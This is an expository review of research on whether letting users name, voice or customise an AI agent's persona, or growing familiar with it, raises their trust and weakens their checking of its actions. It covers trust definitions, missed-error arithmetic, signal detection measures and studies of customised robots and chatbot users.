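# How a user-chosen or familiar AI persona affects the user's vigilance and oversight

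## What a persona is and what supervising an AI agent involves

In September 2026, Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent. An AI agent is software that carries out tasks for its user, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. Suppose a woman sets up a Muse agent. She names it Ruby, makes an avatar for it, picks a voice she likes, and connects her email account and bank card. A week later, Ruby sends a request to her phone for approval to buy a $420 flight to her cousin's wedding. She is the person best placed to notice if the flight is wrong.

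The woman is fictional, but the product works roughly this way. Users can name the agent, create an avatar and adjust how it communicates, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Meta added speech in November, and *Meta makes Muse agents speak* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes custom voices that include a New York accent and a pirate. The agent can also read its user's email, book travel and pay with the user's card, according to *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, offers similar agents called "dots".

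With products like these, the person who chooses the agent's name and face also supervises its work. It is an open question whether choosing or recognising a persona makes users trust the agent more and check it less.

### The persona and the model behind it

A persona is the name, voice, appearance and manner through which an AI system presents itself. The model is the trained system that does the work, such as reading the wedding invitation, comparing flights and composing the request. Ruby runs on Meta's Muse Spark model, as do other people's Muse agents, whatever their owners have named them. Dots likewise share a model, OpenAI's Astra, as Voorhees (2026) notes in *OpenAI's Dots*.

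If the woman renames Ruby "Captain Jack" and gives it the pirate voice, the same model will search the same flights, with about the same chance of picking a wrong one. Cosmetic customization changes an agent's name, voice or look without changing its conduct. Functional customization changes its rules, permissions or behaviour. For example, she might tell the agent never to book anything before reading the whole email thread, or remove its access to her card. She could feel equally responsible for both kinds of change, but only the functional ones give her a reason to expect different work.

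Changing an agent's manner can also change the substance of its work. An instruction to keep messages short, for example, could remove the arrival time from a request when the user needs that detail to judge it. A language model also writes the persona's lines, so asking it for a bolder personality might change what it recommends as well as how it words the recommendation. An experiment on personas therefore has to hold the agent's performance fixed, because otherwise a difference in trust may reflect a difference in the work.

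A company can also put a new model under an old persona. Ruby would keep its name and voice while its error rate went up or down, and the woman could not tell from the voice that her past experience had become a poorer guide to its reliability.

### Four kinds of persona effect

Designing a persona, meaning choosing or making it, may itself affect the user. Meta's AI Studio, a tool for building chatbots, lets people set personality traits and select a voice, according to Social Media Today. People who do this may come to feel psychological ownership, the sense that a thing is theirs whether or not they legally own it. A user can design a persona that doesn't resemble themselves or anyone they have met, as the pirate voice shows.

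A persona can also gain a user's trust by resembling her. Psychologists call the tendency to like and trust those who resemble oneself similarity attraction. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people come to rely on machines, illustrates the idea with software wording. A program can match a dominant user with phrases such as "You should definitely do this" and a submissive one with "Perhaps you should do this". A developer could arrange such a match without telling the user, so a persona could resemble a user who had no part in designing it.

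A persona can also resemble a known person. Hutchinson recalls that in 2023 Meta introduced Messenger chatbots that replied in the style of celebrities. Meta designed these personas, but users could still recognise them. An agent with the voice of a user's brother would be a more intimate case. The question is whether trust in the brother carries over to software that shares only his voice.

Familiarity through use needs none of this. Someone may keep the factory name and the default voice, deal with the agent every day for a year, and find it familiar by the end. This effect is harder to interpret than the others, because a year of use also supplies a year of evidence about how well the agent works. (A "familiar persona" may be either sort: one modelled on a known person, or one that the user has long dealt with.)

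Real cases tend to mix the four. Voorhees, a technology writer, named his dot Puck after the sprite in *A Midsummer Night's Dream*, customised its cartoon character and used it more and more over the following days. He writes that its permission requests let him "get comfortable with expanding what I let Puck do". His case combines design and familiarity, but he credits the pacing of the requests, which is neither. A New Yorker who gives her agent a New York accent combines design with resemblance to herself, and if the accent is also her father's, the persona resembles a known person too. Her behaviour alone could not show which of these influenced it.

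### What the supervisor thinks and does

Overseeing an agent means noticing and judging what it does, and stopping or correcting it where needed. Some oversight happens before the agent starts. For example, Tom's Guide's *Meta just launched an AI that can actually run your life online* explains that a user can give Muse access to email without letting it send messages. The rest happens during and after the work. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* says users can review a dot's work, change its direction and pause it at any time.

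Several terms for the supervisor's state of mind and conduct sound alike, and the wedding flight example helps to distinguish them. Suppose Ruby proposes a flight that lands on Friday night, after the ceremony. The model took the Saturday date from the original invitation and missed a later email in which the cousin moved the ceremony to Friday afternoon.

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. The woman trusts Ruby if she expects its booking to get her to the wedding. Other researchers use the word for a willingness to take the risk, which is closer to an intention. *Trust Us*, a paper that compares the two most cited definitions, connects them by proposing that people form the intention by weighing their attitude against the risk they perceive. On this account, the woman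 could think equally well of Ruby both times but agree to a $420 flight and refuse a $4,000 one. Using "trust" only for the attitude lets us describe how she regards Ruby without assuming what she will do.

Reliance means acting on the agent's output or letting the agent act. She relies on Ruby when she taps "approve". Because this flight is wrong, her approval is also overreliance, which means accepting a wrong output or action. Reliance does not require much trust. She may have doubts and approve anyway because the fare expires in ten minutes.

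Checking, or verification, means examining an output or action before accepting it. The woman is checking when she searches her email for the cousin's name and compares the date with the itinerary. She can check the agent's work and then rely on it once she is satisfied. Her approval doesn't prove that she checked, because the app records the same tap whether she spent five minutes in her inbox or approved in half a second.

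Vigilance is sustained attention to an agent's actions in order to notice errors. Unlike a check of one booking, it has to last through all the agent's other requests that week and cover anything the agent does without sending a request. If she is being vigilant, she might open the log of completed actions and find that Ruby has already told the cousin to expect her on Saturday.

Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less than its failure rate warrants. The woman is complacent if she has stopped reading the itineraries when Ruby gets one booking in ten wrong. If Ruby made a mistake only once in ten million bookings, it would be sensible not to read them. Lee and See describe a well-known case in which the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground.

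Automation bias is following an automated recommendation instead of looking for evidence oneself. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) includes cases in which people favour the system's suggestion despite contrary information. The woman half remembers her cousin saying "Friday" on the phone, sees "Saturday" in Ruby's message, and approves. This is an error of commission, a wrong action taken on the machine's advice. If she failed to rebook because Ruby never alerted her to a problem, that would be an error of omission. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping phenomena in which attention plays the central part.

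### The worry as an argument

These terms make it possible to state the concern about personas step by step.

1. Choosing or recognising a persona raises a user's trust in an agent without making the agent more reliable.
2. People who trust an agent more check it less.
3. Less checking lets more errors through.
4. Deployments of agents count on users' checks.

Therefore, such personas weaken oversight.

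Each premise can be true or false independently of the others, so each needs its own evidence. For example, a questionnaire in which people report more trust in an avatar they made would support only part of premise 1.

Premise 1 claims that a persona raises trust and that reliability does not rise with it. Either claim might be false. A persona might not raise trust, and a pirate voice could well lower it. Trust might also rise along with reliability, which can happen when the customization is functional or when long use has taught someone what the agent does well. Even when a persona raises only trust, the user's judgment may improve. Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do, and overtrust as trust that exceeds its capability. A user who began with too little trust in a good agent would be better calibrated after a modest rise.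 The worry applies to users whose trust the persona raises above the agent's capability, or whose trust was already too high.

Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, describes the idea that trust reduces checking as an assumption that chatbot research inherited from older work on automation and has seldom tested directly in everyday use. Trust may not always determine whether someone checks. In Lee and See's account, beliefs shape attitudes such as trust, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only as far as circumstances such as limited time allow. The woman may trust Ruby completely and still check every payment out of habit, or distrust it and be too busy to look. A persona might also reduce checking without affecting trust, for example if she felt rude questioning a voice that sounded like her aunt's. In that case the argument would not need premise 2,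 and its conclusion could still be true.

The harm from skipping a check depends on how likely the check was to expose a mistake. If an agent makes *E* mistakes, the user checks a share *c* of its proposals, and a check exposes a mistake with probability *d*, then the number of mistakes that get through is *E* × (1 − *c* × *d*). For illustration, if 100 bookings include 10 mistakes, a user who checks 80% of the bookings, and whose checks expose three mistakes in four, lets 4 through. If she halves her checking, 7 get through. If her checks are only glances at the price, which expose one mistake in twenty, halving them raises the number from 9.6 to 9.8. The formula assumes that she checks right and wrong bookings equally often. A user who focused her checks on expensive or unfamiliar purchases could check less and catch as many mistakes as before.

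How much depends on the user's check varies with the product and the action. According to Axios, Muse's proposals go through a separate system, Sentinel, which allows them, blocks them or sends them to the user. The user's attention makes no difference when Sentinel blocks an action, but her judgement is a large part of the protection when Sentinel sends the action to her. Meta's executives told Axios they were aware that people who must approve every small thing may start approving by reflex. The consequences of a mistaken approval also vary. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a dot that notices a price cut on a recently bought television and starts a refund request once its user approves. If the dot has misread the shop's policy, the shop will probably refuse the refund. When the woman approves the flight to the wedding, however, no other person checks the purchase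 before her card is charged.

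## Trust, reliance and checking are different things

Two premises of the argument about personas are that people who trust an agent more check it less, and that less checking lets more errors through. Both can be tested without a persona. Researchers have studied them with luggage scanners, chatbots and word puzzles, but have not all measured the same thing.

### What studies measure

Most studies of trust in AI record at least one of five outcomes. They are listed here from the furthest from oversight to the closest:

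1. Trust questionnaires: how much users say they trust the agent.
2. Choices in economic games: how many points or how much money players hand to an AI in the hope of getting more back.
3. Compliance: whether users follow the agent's advice or approve its proposal.
4. Checking: whether users examine an output before they accept it.
5. Errors caught: how many of the agent's mistakes users notice and stop.

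A persona could change one of these outcomes without changing the next, so evidence about the first is weak evidence about the fifth.

Questionnaire scores do carry some information. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure competent use of generative AI, describes a three-item trust scale. The scores predicted whether people intended to rely on a system, and changed when researchers varied how trustworthy it was. But the review also says that a trust score alone, high or low, doesn't show good judgment. If the woman rates her trust in Ruby at six out of seven, we still don't know whether Ruby deserves that rating, or what the woman will do when the request for the $420 flight arrives.

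In an economic game, people show trust by risking something of value. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) used a game in which each participant received 100 points, convertible into money, and could send any number of them to an AI. The AI received three times that number and decided how many to return. A player who sent 40 points kept 60, and if the AI returned half of its 120, the player finished with 120. Players knew that the AI aimed to maximise its own points, so sending them was a bet on its generosity. With Ruby, the woman needs to know whether it has misread an email, which the game doesn't test because players have no work to inspect for mistakes.

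Compliance is closer to supervision, because the user accepts or refuses a particular piece of advice. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) measures it with a "switch rate", which is how often participants who first answered a question alone adopt the AI's answer when it differs from theirs. Switching is correct when the AI is right, so a high switch rate indicates overreliance only on questions the AI got wrong.

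People can also comply without much trust, as the woman might if the fare were about to expire. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) found something similar in interviews with students. They doubted the AI's competence, citing shallow reasoning and poor mathematics, and trusted human experts more, but they relied more on the AI. The paper attributes this largely to social barriers that students face when turning to an expert but not when turning to an AI.

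Even checking and catching errors are different things. The woman might open her cousin's emails and skim past the word "Friday". She might also reject every third request on principle and stop a few bad bookings without checking anything. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) therefore measured separately whether participants flagged errors in an AI's reasoning, agreed with its verdict, and said they would trust it with similar judgments.

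Errors caught is the best of the five measures for judging oversight, but it requires the researcher to know which outputs were wrong. That usually means planting errors or choosing tasks with known answers.

### How missed errors add up

The formula for the mistakes that get through in Ruby's bookings already covers the premise that less checking lets more errors through. With the agent's workload and error rate written separately, it becomes:

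missed errors = *N* × *e* × (1 − *v* × *r*)

Here *N* is the number of actions, *e* the share that are wrong, *v* the share the user inspects, and *r* the share of inspected errors she recognises.

Suppose an agent takes 200 actions, ten of them are wrong, and the user recognises 90% of the errors she inspects. If she inspects 80% of the actions, she catches 7.2 errors on average and misses 2.8. If she inspects 60%, she catches 5.4 and misses 4.6. Cutting her checking by a quarter raises the number of missed errors by almost two thirds.

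She could also reach 4.6 missed errors if she still inspected 80% of the actions but recognised only 67.5% of the errors in them. A study that counted how often people opened the details of a request would show no change in her behaviour. To learn whether a persona weakens oversight, a researcher needs to measure both *v* and *r*, or count the missed errors directly.

### Ability to tell good from bad, and readiness to approve

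The formula leaves out the good actions that a supervisor stops by mistake. These matter because a user who rejected everything would miss no errors but get no use from her agent. Signal detection theory covers both kinds of mistake. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who must detect inaccurate or unfair outputs.

The theory assumes that the evidence is imperfect. Wrong bookings tend to look more suspicious than right ones, but some wrong ones look ordinary and some right ones look odd. A supervisor's results therefore depend on her sensitivity (*d′*), which is how well she can tell wrong bookings from right ones, and her criterion (*c*), which is how much suspicion she requires before she objects.

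Both can be worked out from two percentages. The hit rate, *H*, is the share of bad actions that she flags, and the false alarm rate, *F*, is the share of good actions that she flags. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the standard formulas:

*d′* = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*)

*c* = −0.5 × [*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)]

The function *Z* turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. *Z*(50%) is 0, *Z*(80%) is about 0.84 and *Z*(10%) is about −1.28.

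Suppose a supervisor flags 80% of bad actions and 10% of good ones in her first month. Her *d′* is 0.84 + 1.28, or about 2.12, and her *c* is about 0.22. Some months later she flags 65% of bad actions and 5% of good ones, so her *d′* is about 2.03 and her *c* is about 0.63. Her ability to tell good actions from bad has hardly changed, but she now wants more evidence before she objects.

It helps to put these rates into numbers of actions. Say the agent takes 2,000 actions in each period and 100 of them are bad:

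| | Early | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Bad actions missed | 20 | 35 |
| Good actions flagged | 190 | 95 |
| Correct decisions | 89.5% | 93.5% |

She lets through 15 more bad actions, but a larger share of her decisions are correct because good actions are so much more common. A study that reported only her accuracy would show an improvement.

She has exchanged 95 needless interruptions for 15 missed errors, which is an improvement if a missed error is less than about six times as bad for her as a needless interruption. That might be true of a refund request that the shop would refuse anyway, but it almost certainly isn't true of a flight that lands after the wedding.

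She seems to have flagged fewer actions because she wanted stronger grounds for a flag, not because she had stopped looking at some of them. Her flags of bad actions fell by about a fifth, while her flags of good ones fell by half. If she had simply stopped looking at some actions, both would have fallen by the same proportion.

Benk and Miller found that the design of an AI aid can shift the criterion without a detectable change in accuracy. They showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present. Some people worked alone. Others saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, either with nothing added, with explanations, or with tools for exploring alternatives. Another group got help exploring the evidence but no recommendation.

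A hit in this experiment meant spotting a theme that was present, so a lower *c* meant people needed less evidence to say yes. All three kinds of recommendation lowered *c* by between 0.19 and 0.34 compared with working alone. Benk and Miller found no significant differences between the groups in *d′* or overall accuracy. People who knew more about the task were better at it, but their *c* was no different. The experiment shows that recommendations can make people readier to say yes without measurably changing their overall accuracy. It used word puzzles and no persona, so it didn't test the effect of a name or a voice.

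### Whether trust lowers checking

The premise that people who trust an agent more check it less is harder to settle, because it depends on what people do. Older research on automation offers another explanation for reduced checking. The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, by Parasuraman and Manzey, found that complacency appears when a person's other tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Complacency affected both experts and novices, and simple practice did not overcome it. Automation bias also affected both groups, whether people worked alone or in teams, and neither training nor instructions prevented it.

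On this account, the woman might approve the wrong flight because the request arrived between two meetings, and she might have done the same for an agent with no name or face. Trust could still contribute, since people may be more willing to look away from a system they trust. But when a busy supervisor misses an error, that does not by itself show that she trusted the agent too much.

*The Effects of Person and Machine Characteristics on Operator Use and Monitoring* (Drzakowski, 2005) measured trust, liking and missed errors together in an experiment on airport screening. In it, 253 undergraduates had 20 minutes to search X-ray images of luggage for guns and knives. They won 100 points for finding a weapon, lost 100 for missing one and lost 10 for each minute. An automatic screener, the "Automatic Weapon Detector", could recommend searching or clearing a bag.

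At first, students could decide for each bag whether to use the screener. They rarely used it or disagreed with it, so Drzakowski made it run on every bag for the other half of the sample. She analysed monitoring only in this second group, of 124 students. Her main measure was the share of the screener's wrong recommendations that a student rejected.

Among students who had a choice, those who trusted the screener more used it more. Among those who had to use it, students who reported more trust after the task had rejected fewer of its wrong recommendations. The standardised coefficient was −0.36, meaning that a student one standard deviation higher in trust was about a third of a standard deviation lower in errors caught. For trust measured before the task, the coefficient was only −0.15, and it was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.11). (The thesis's abstract describes the effect on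 monitoring as positive, but the results run the other way.)

Only trust measured after the task can be affected by what happened during it. A student who had caught the screener in six mistakes had good reason to trust it less by the end of the session. The stronger result, which used trust measured afterwards, may therefore show that catching errors lowers trust, so the weaker result, which used trust measured beforehand, is the better test of the premise.

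The findings on liking also leave the direction of influence unclear. Students who liked the screener more used it much more (*r* = 0.61, where 1 would be a perfect correlation), and an exploratory analysis found that they also monitored it less. Drzakowski argued that liking led to use, but she measured liking only at the end. Students who had to use the screener ended up liking it more than students who had a choice, which suggests that use also led to liking.

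The experiment also tested something close to cosmetic customization. The training script called the screener "your automated assistant" for some students and "the Automatic Weapon Detector" for others, hoping to make the first group like it more. Average liking was 3.04 with the friendly name and 2.87 with the technical one on a five-point scale, which was not a significant difference. A phrase in a training script is a minimal persona, and the students did not choose it. Still, a friendly name may not even produce the liking that is supposed to weaken oversight.

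The students also had just one task and little to look at besides the image of the bag, which stayed on the screen while the screener worked. If Parasuraman and Manzey are right about attention, complacency was unlikely to show in this setting, and any small effect of trust on monitoring in it might be larger among people with other things to do.

Recent work on chatbots gives less support to the idea that people who trust more check less. Pyae asked 153 frequent users how far they agreed with two statements, "I generally trust the chatbot's answers" and "Before I act on chatbot information, I double-check it". The correlation between their answers was 0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.17), so how much someone trusted chatbots didn't help predict whether they said they checked. About two thirds said they double-checked, while only 37% said they trusted the answers. Some respondents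 described checking as a habit they kept up even when they trusted the chatbot.

The survey rules out a moderate or strong link in this sample, but not a weak one. When Pyae removed five people who gave the same answer to every question, the correlation became −0.12, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.04. Most respondents were students, and about three quarters worked or studied in computing or engineering, so they may have been unusually aware of what chatbots get wrong. The survey measured each attitude or habit with a single question, and people who know they ought to check may say they do even when they don't.

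The survey is also hard to apply to personas because it compares different people, whereas the worry is about what happens when the same person comes to trust an agent more. Careful people may check a lot, find few errors, and so trust the AI a lot too. That would push the correlation upwards even if each of them would check less after a rise in trust. Likewise, people who dislike AI may neither trust it nor bother to check it. A survey taken at one moment cannot separate these possibilities.

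Records of real conversations don't rely on self-report. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) used a language model to classify users' replies in 489,283 exchanges with chatbots. In about 369,000 of these, the user was replying to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. Users asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer, in 28.7% of those exchanges, and carried on without any visible check in the rest.

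That figure does not show that Pyae's respondents were exaggerating. Someone who says she double-checks might do so only for answers she plans to act on, and 68% of the respondents said they always verified factual content, compared with 37% for creative ideas. She might also check outside the chat, where Biswas and Lin could not see it. She would often have to, because only 1.33% of the chatbots' answers included a web address, although 32% invoked research, experts or some other authority. The survey measured trust but did not observe checking, and the conversations include no measure of trust.

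Even when an AI system required their approval at set points, some users said they would trust its output without additional human checking. Islam, Sami and colleagues built CoSLR, a system for reviewing scientific literature (*Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, 2026). AI agents draft research questions, search terms, summaries and reports, and the researcher must confirm the results at set points before work continues. After about 15 minutes with the system, 63 participants rated how far they would trust its summaries and reports without additional human checking. Twenty-two chose 4 or 5 out of 5, another 22 chose the midpoint, and 19 chose 1 or 2.

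About a third of participants said they were willing to accept the summaries unchecked. That share is worrying for a system that relies on the user as its safeguard, since a participant with this attitude could pass a checkpoint with a single click. But the study did not observe whether anyone checked, and Islam and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory. The question also combined trust and checking in one rating, so it measures how many people feel ready to skip the check but not whether trust is the reason.

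The premise is plausible, but these studies support it poorly. The best evidence is the link between trust and missed errors in the screening experiment, and that link was weak when trust was measured first. None of the studies raised people's trust without changing the agent and then measured how much they checked.

### When more trust is a mistake

Even a clear finding that trust lowers checking would not show that trust does harm. Suppose an update cuts an agent's error rate from 5% to 3%, and its user notices, trusts it more, and inspects 60% of its actions instead of 80%. If she still recognises 90% of the errors she inspects, then in 200 actions she misses 200 × 0.03 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.9), or about 2.8 errors. That is about as many as she missed before the update, with 40 fewer inspections.

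*Beyond AI advice* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a signal detection model of taking advice. A tendency to accept the AI's advice improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person, but can make them worse when the person is more accurate. When the two are about equally accurate, it is best to have no tendency to either accept or reject the advice.

To show that a persona causes overreliance, a researcher has to give participants with and without the persona the same proposals, containing the same errors. Benk and Miller kept their AI's outputs the same across groups. Drzakowski's differed because she wanted to vary trust through the screener's accuracy. She told some students that the screener was right 85% of the time and others that it was right 65% of the time, and it performed accordingly, so extra trust in the 85% screener would have been justified.

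Participants must also have the same information about the agent's reliability, the same stakes, the same time available and the same effort required for each check. If one version of an app puts the cousin's email next to the "approve" button and another hides it behind three menus, people will check more in the first version whatever the agent is called. Researchers should also randomly assign who gets a persona, or who gets to choose one, because people who enjoy designing a character for their agent may have trusted it more from the start.

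The test should include good proposals as well as bad ones. Suppose people approve 20% of the bad proposals from a plain agent and 35% when the same agent has a persona. From these figures alone, we couldn't tell whether the persona made people worse at spotting errors or readier to approve anything. If approval of good proposals also rose, from 90% to 95%, the figures would match those of the supervisor above, whose criterion moved while her sensitivity stayed nearly the same. The problem to fix would then be the greater readiness to approve, and teaching people to recognise errors would probably do little about it.

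Finally, participants need other tasks to do at the same time. A person in a laboratory with one agent and one task may check everything, whatever the agent's name or voice, but the woman with the wedding flight has a job, a full inbox and several other requests from Ruby waiting on her phone.

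## Personas that users design themselves

The woman named her agent Ruby, made it an avatar and tried out several voices before it could look for flights. These choices may have changed how she regards the agent's proposals, though they didn't make it better at reading an invitation. Researchers have a theory of how this change could happen and have tested parts of it since at least 2007, mostly in studies of robots and mostly with questionnaires.

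### How designing a persona could raise trust

The theory has five steps:

1. The user puts effort into the persona and controls how it turns out.
2. Effort and control give her a feeling of psychological ownership.
3. She comes to treat the agent as an extension of herself.
4. She thinks well of herself, so she thinks well of the agent.
5. Because she thinks well of the agent, she trusts it.

Psychological ownership has three sources, according to Dalangin, Gordon and Roy (2024), in *Positive Interactions With Intelligent Technology Through Psychological Ownership*: control over a thing, intimate knowledge of it, and an investment of oneself in it. Setting up Ruby offered the woman some of each. She decided how it would sound, learned what the settings did and gave up an evening to it. (Had she cloned her own voice for the agent, it would also have resembled her, which might raise trust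 for a different reason.)

The theory draws on two well-known effects. The IKEA effect is people's tendency to value a thing more because they have put their own labour into it. The endowment effect is their tendency to value a thing more simply because they own it. For example, someone given a mug may refuse to sell it for $8, even though they would not have paid $5 for it in a shop. The endowment effect could apply to an agent with factory settings as soon as the woman regards it as hers, while the IKEA effect requires her to do some of the work.

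*Can IKEA effect promote empathy for agents?* (2023) describes a study in which the IKEA effect, the tendency to value things more when one has made them, appeared at age five. Among five- and six-year-olds, the effect did not depend on how much effort the child had made, and feelings of ownership alone did not explain it. Adults may differ, but labour might raise a thing's value through something other than ownership, such as pride.

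The claim that thinking well of an agent leads users to trust it also needs its own evidence. A man can be proud of a bookcase he built and still not trust it to hold his heaviest books. Similarly, the woman could be fond of Ruby and show the avatar to her friends while doubting that the agent reads email carefully.

### Robots that people built or customized

*I Am My Robot* (Groom et al., 2009) tested whether building a robot makes it feel like part of the builder. The 56 participants each assembled a humanoid robot or a robot car, then played a game with it or with one they believed someone else had assembled. Those who used their own robot extended their sense of self into it more and preferred its personality. Participants also extended themselves more into the cars than into the humanoids, perhaps because a humanoid looks more like another person.

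In *Customizing Robot Personality* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), 79 people planned an event with a humanoid or a non-humanoid robot. About half could set the robot's personality with five sliders, one of which ran from "Quiet & Reserved" to "Talkative & Enthusiastic". Customizing improved rapport, mainly with the non-humanoid robot. It also made the robots, especially the humanoid, seem less like independent social beings.

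A user who sees her agent as a tool may feel freer to overrule it, in which case customization could make supervision easier. The experiment did not test this. It also could not separate the effect of designing a robot from the effect of the resulting personality, because people without sliders talked to a robot that stayed at the middle setting on every trait, so the two groups' robots had different personalities.

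Penn State's *Some assembly required to boost robot ratings* describes a 2016 experiment by Yuan Sun and S. Shyam Sundar with 80 students. Some set up a tabletop robot themselves, adding its battery and preparing its software, while others watched a researcher do it. All of them then spent five to ten minutes getting the robot to say greetings and dance. Students who had set up the robot felt more accomplishment and ownership, and they tended to view it more positively. The Daily Dot quotes the paper as also reporting a higher "sense of self-agency".

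However, students who found the set-up too difficult gave lower ratings to both the robot and the interaction. Sun and Sundar did not vary the difficulty of the task, so students who disliked the robot may have remembered the set-up as harder. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that more effort always produces more attachment.

A much larger experiment also casts doubt on the role of effort. In *Vibe Interventions*, Ahmed, Alomar and colleagues (2026) had a language model generate small apps to help people walk more, eat better or spend less time on their phones. Of the 300 participants, 240 got a generated app and 60 got a ready-made one. The researchers independently varied whether the model knew the participant's interests and whether the participant could ask for revisions.

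Tailoring an app to people's interests made them feel more ownership of it, but giving them the chance to revise it had no detectable effect. Among people who could revise the app, those who did so more often felt less ownership, perhaps only because people keep revising what they dislike. The result about the chance to revise is harder to dismiss, because the researchers assigned that chance at random. If a good fit matters more than the user's effort, a company could make a user feel ownership of a persona by tailoring it to her, without asking her to design anything.

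Ahmed and colleagues, however, cite contrary findings from earlier work on AI-written text, where more influence over the text increased users' sense of ownership but personalization alone did not. In their own experiment, none of the generated apps did detectably better than the ready-made one on the preregistered outcomes.

In 2022, three researchers at Bielefeld University tested whether customizing a robot affects trust in it. Participants customized a robot a lot, a little, or not at all. Those who customized it felt more ownership and more trust than those who did not. Ownership "mediated" the effect on trust, meaning that differences in ownership statistically accounted for at least part of it.

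The result supports the theory more directly than the others do, but it does not show that ownership caused the trust. The researchers controlled who customized the robot but could not control who felt ownership of it. Participants who happened to like the finished robot might have reported more ownership and more trust for that reason alone.

In *Off My Chest with My Robot?*, Lacroix, Landwehr and colleagues (2025) later tried to vary ownership directly. The team, which included all three Bielefeld researchers, asked some people to imagine owning a robot and others to imagine a walk in nature. Imagined ownership affected how likeable people found the robot, but not how much they trusted it or disclosed to it. Imagining owning a robot is a poor substitute for owning one, but a change in liking without a change in trust is what one would expect if the last step of the theory fails.

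### Random advice from a customized robot

These experiments recorded how people felt about a robot, which is weak evidence of how they would respond to its bad advice. Ahmed, Giuliani and colleagues measured both feelings and behavior in *Customisation's impact on strengthening affective bonds and decision-making with socially assistive robots* (2024). They invited 62 people to customize a small humanoid robot and then take its advice in a gambling game.

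Every participant could make cosmetic changes to the robot by naming it, adjusting the pitch and speed of its voice, choosing the colour of its lights, and attaching stickers and 3D-printed parts. The researchers then staged a fault in which a "lost connection" message appeared and the robot shut down. For 31 participants, the robot came back as they had designed it. The other 31 got a replacement with default settings, which introduced itself as "NAO", the name of the model.

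In the game, participants pumped up balloons on a screen. Each pump added points but could burst the balloon, and a burst balloon earned nothing. The bursting point varied between balloons and averaged 16 pumps. Participants played 30 balloons alone, then 30 with the robot. With the robot, they had to press "Help" before they could collect their points, and the robot then recommended inflating further or stopping.

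The researchers told participants that the robot had learned from watching them play, but it actually chose between two recommendations at random, with equal chances of either. The customized and default robots therefore gave equally good advice, so a difference in performance could not explain any difference in trust between the groups.

| Outcome | Customized robot compared with default robot |
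|---|---|
| Feeling of ownership | Higher: 3.97 against 2.85 on a seven-point scale (*p* = 0.003) |
| Trust | No detectable difference (*p* = 0.93) |
| Liking | No detectable difference (*p* = 0.87) |
| Following the advice | Similar in graphs, with no statistical test |
| Pumps after the advice | No detectable difference (*p* = 0.60) |
| Risk-taking | No detectable difference (*p* = 0.15) |
| Time to decide after advice to stop | Longer (*p* = 0.03) |
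| Time to decide after advice to inflate | No detectable difference (*p* = 0.58) |

Customizing the robot with a few stickers and a name increased participants' sense of ownership by 0.78 standard deviations, a large effect for such a small change. According to the theory, ownership should lead to liking and trust, but the researchers found no sign of either effect.

The robot's advice was random, but it influenced participants whether or not they had designed the robot. Both groups pumped more after the robot recommended inflating than after it recommended stopping. In interviews, 42% of participants said its predictions were accurate and another 27% said they were partly accurate.

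The comparison of how often each group followed the advice is weaker than the rest. The data did not follow a bell curve and contained many ties, so the Bristol researchers judged standard tests unsuitable and relied on comparing graphs by eye to call the rates "similar". A permutation test would have handled both problems. It reshuffles participants between the groups thousands of times and counts how often chance alone produces a difference as large as the observed one.

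The researchers planned to treat faster decisions as a sign of stronger persuasion. By that standard, the customized robot was less persuasive when it recommended stopping, because people took longer to decide. After seeing the results, the researchers instead interpreted the slower decisions as a sign that people were more engaged and thought more carefully.

Ownership might make people more careful, but a participant might also have paused because she disagreed with the robot or was looking at the stickers. The delay appeared after only one kind of advice, and nobody predicted it, so it needs to be tested again before anyone relies on it.

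The design may also have hidden an effect of customization. Everyone in the comparison group had customized a robot a few minutes earlier, so if customizing makes people trust robots in general more, it would have done so in both groups and comparing them would not reveal it. Also, people who kept their own robot took advice from a machine they had just seen break down, while the others got a new one. Lower trust after the breakdown might have cancelled out higher trust from customization.

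Participants also couldn't check in advance whether one more pump would burst the balloon, whereas the woman can search her inbox for the date of the wedding. The experiment is evidence about whether people follow a customized robot's advice, but not about whether they would look for errors in its work.

### How much the null result can show

The Bristol study had 31 people in each group, so it could reliably detect only fairly large effects. Even if customization does nothing, the average scores of two groups will differ by chance, typically by about √(2/*n*) standard deviations of the individual scores, where *n* is the number of people in each group. In this study, that is about 0.25 standard deviations.

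Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning that if the effect is real, 80% of studies like theirs would find it statistically significant. With the usual 5% threshold, this requires an effect 2.8 times as large as the typical chance difference:

smallest effect with 80% power = 2.8 × √(2/31) ≈ 0.71 standard deviations

With an effect of that size, the average person with a customized robot would trust it more than about three quarters of the people with a default one trust theirs. If customizing raised trust by 0.3 standard deviations, which could still matter across millions of users, a study of this size would have only about a 22% chance of detecting it. Raising that chance to 80% would take roughly 175 people per group.

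The groups' trust ratings differed by about 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly half a standard deviation in either direction. This makes a large effect on trust unlikely in this setting, but a modest increase or decrease remains possible. How often people followed the advice was compared by eye, which doesn't put similar limits on the size of that effect.

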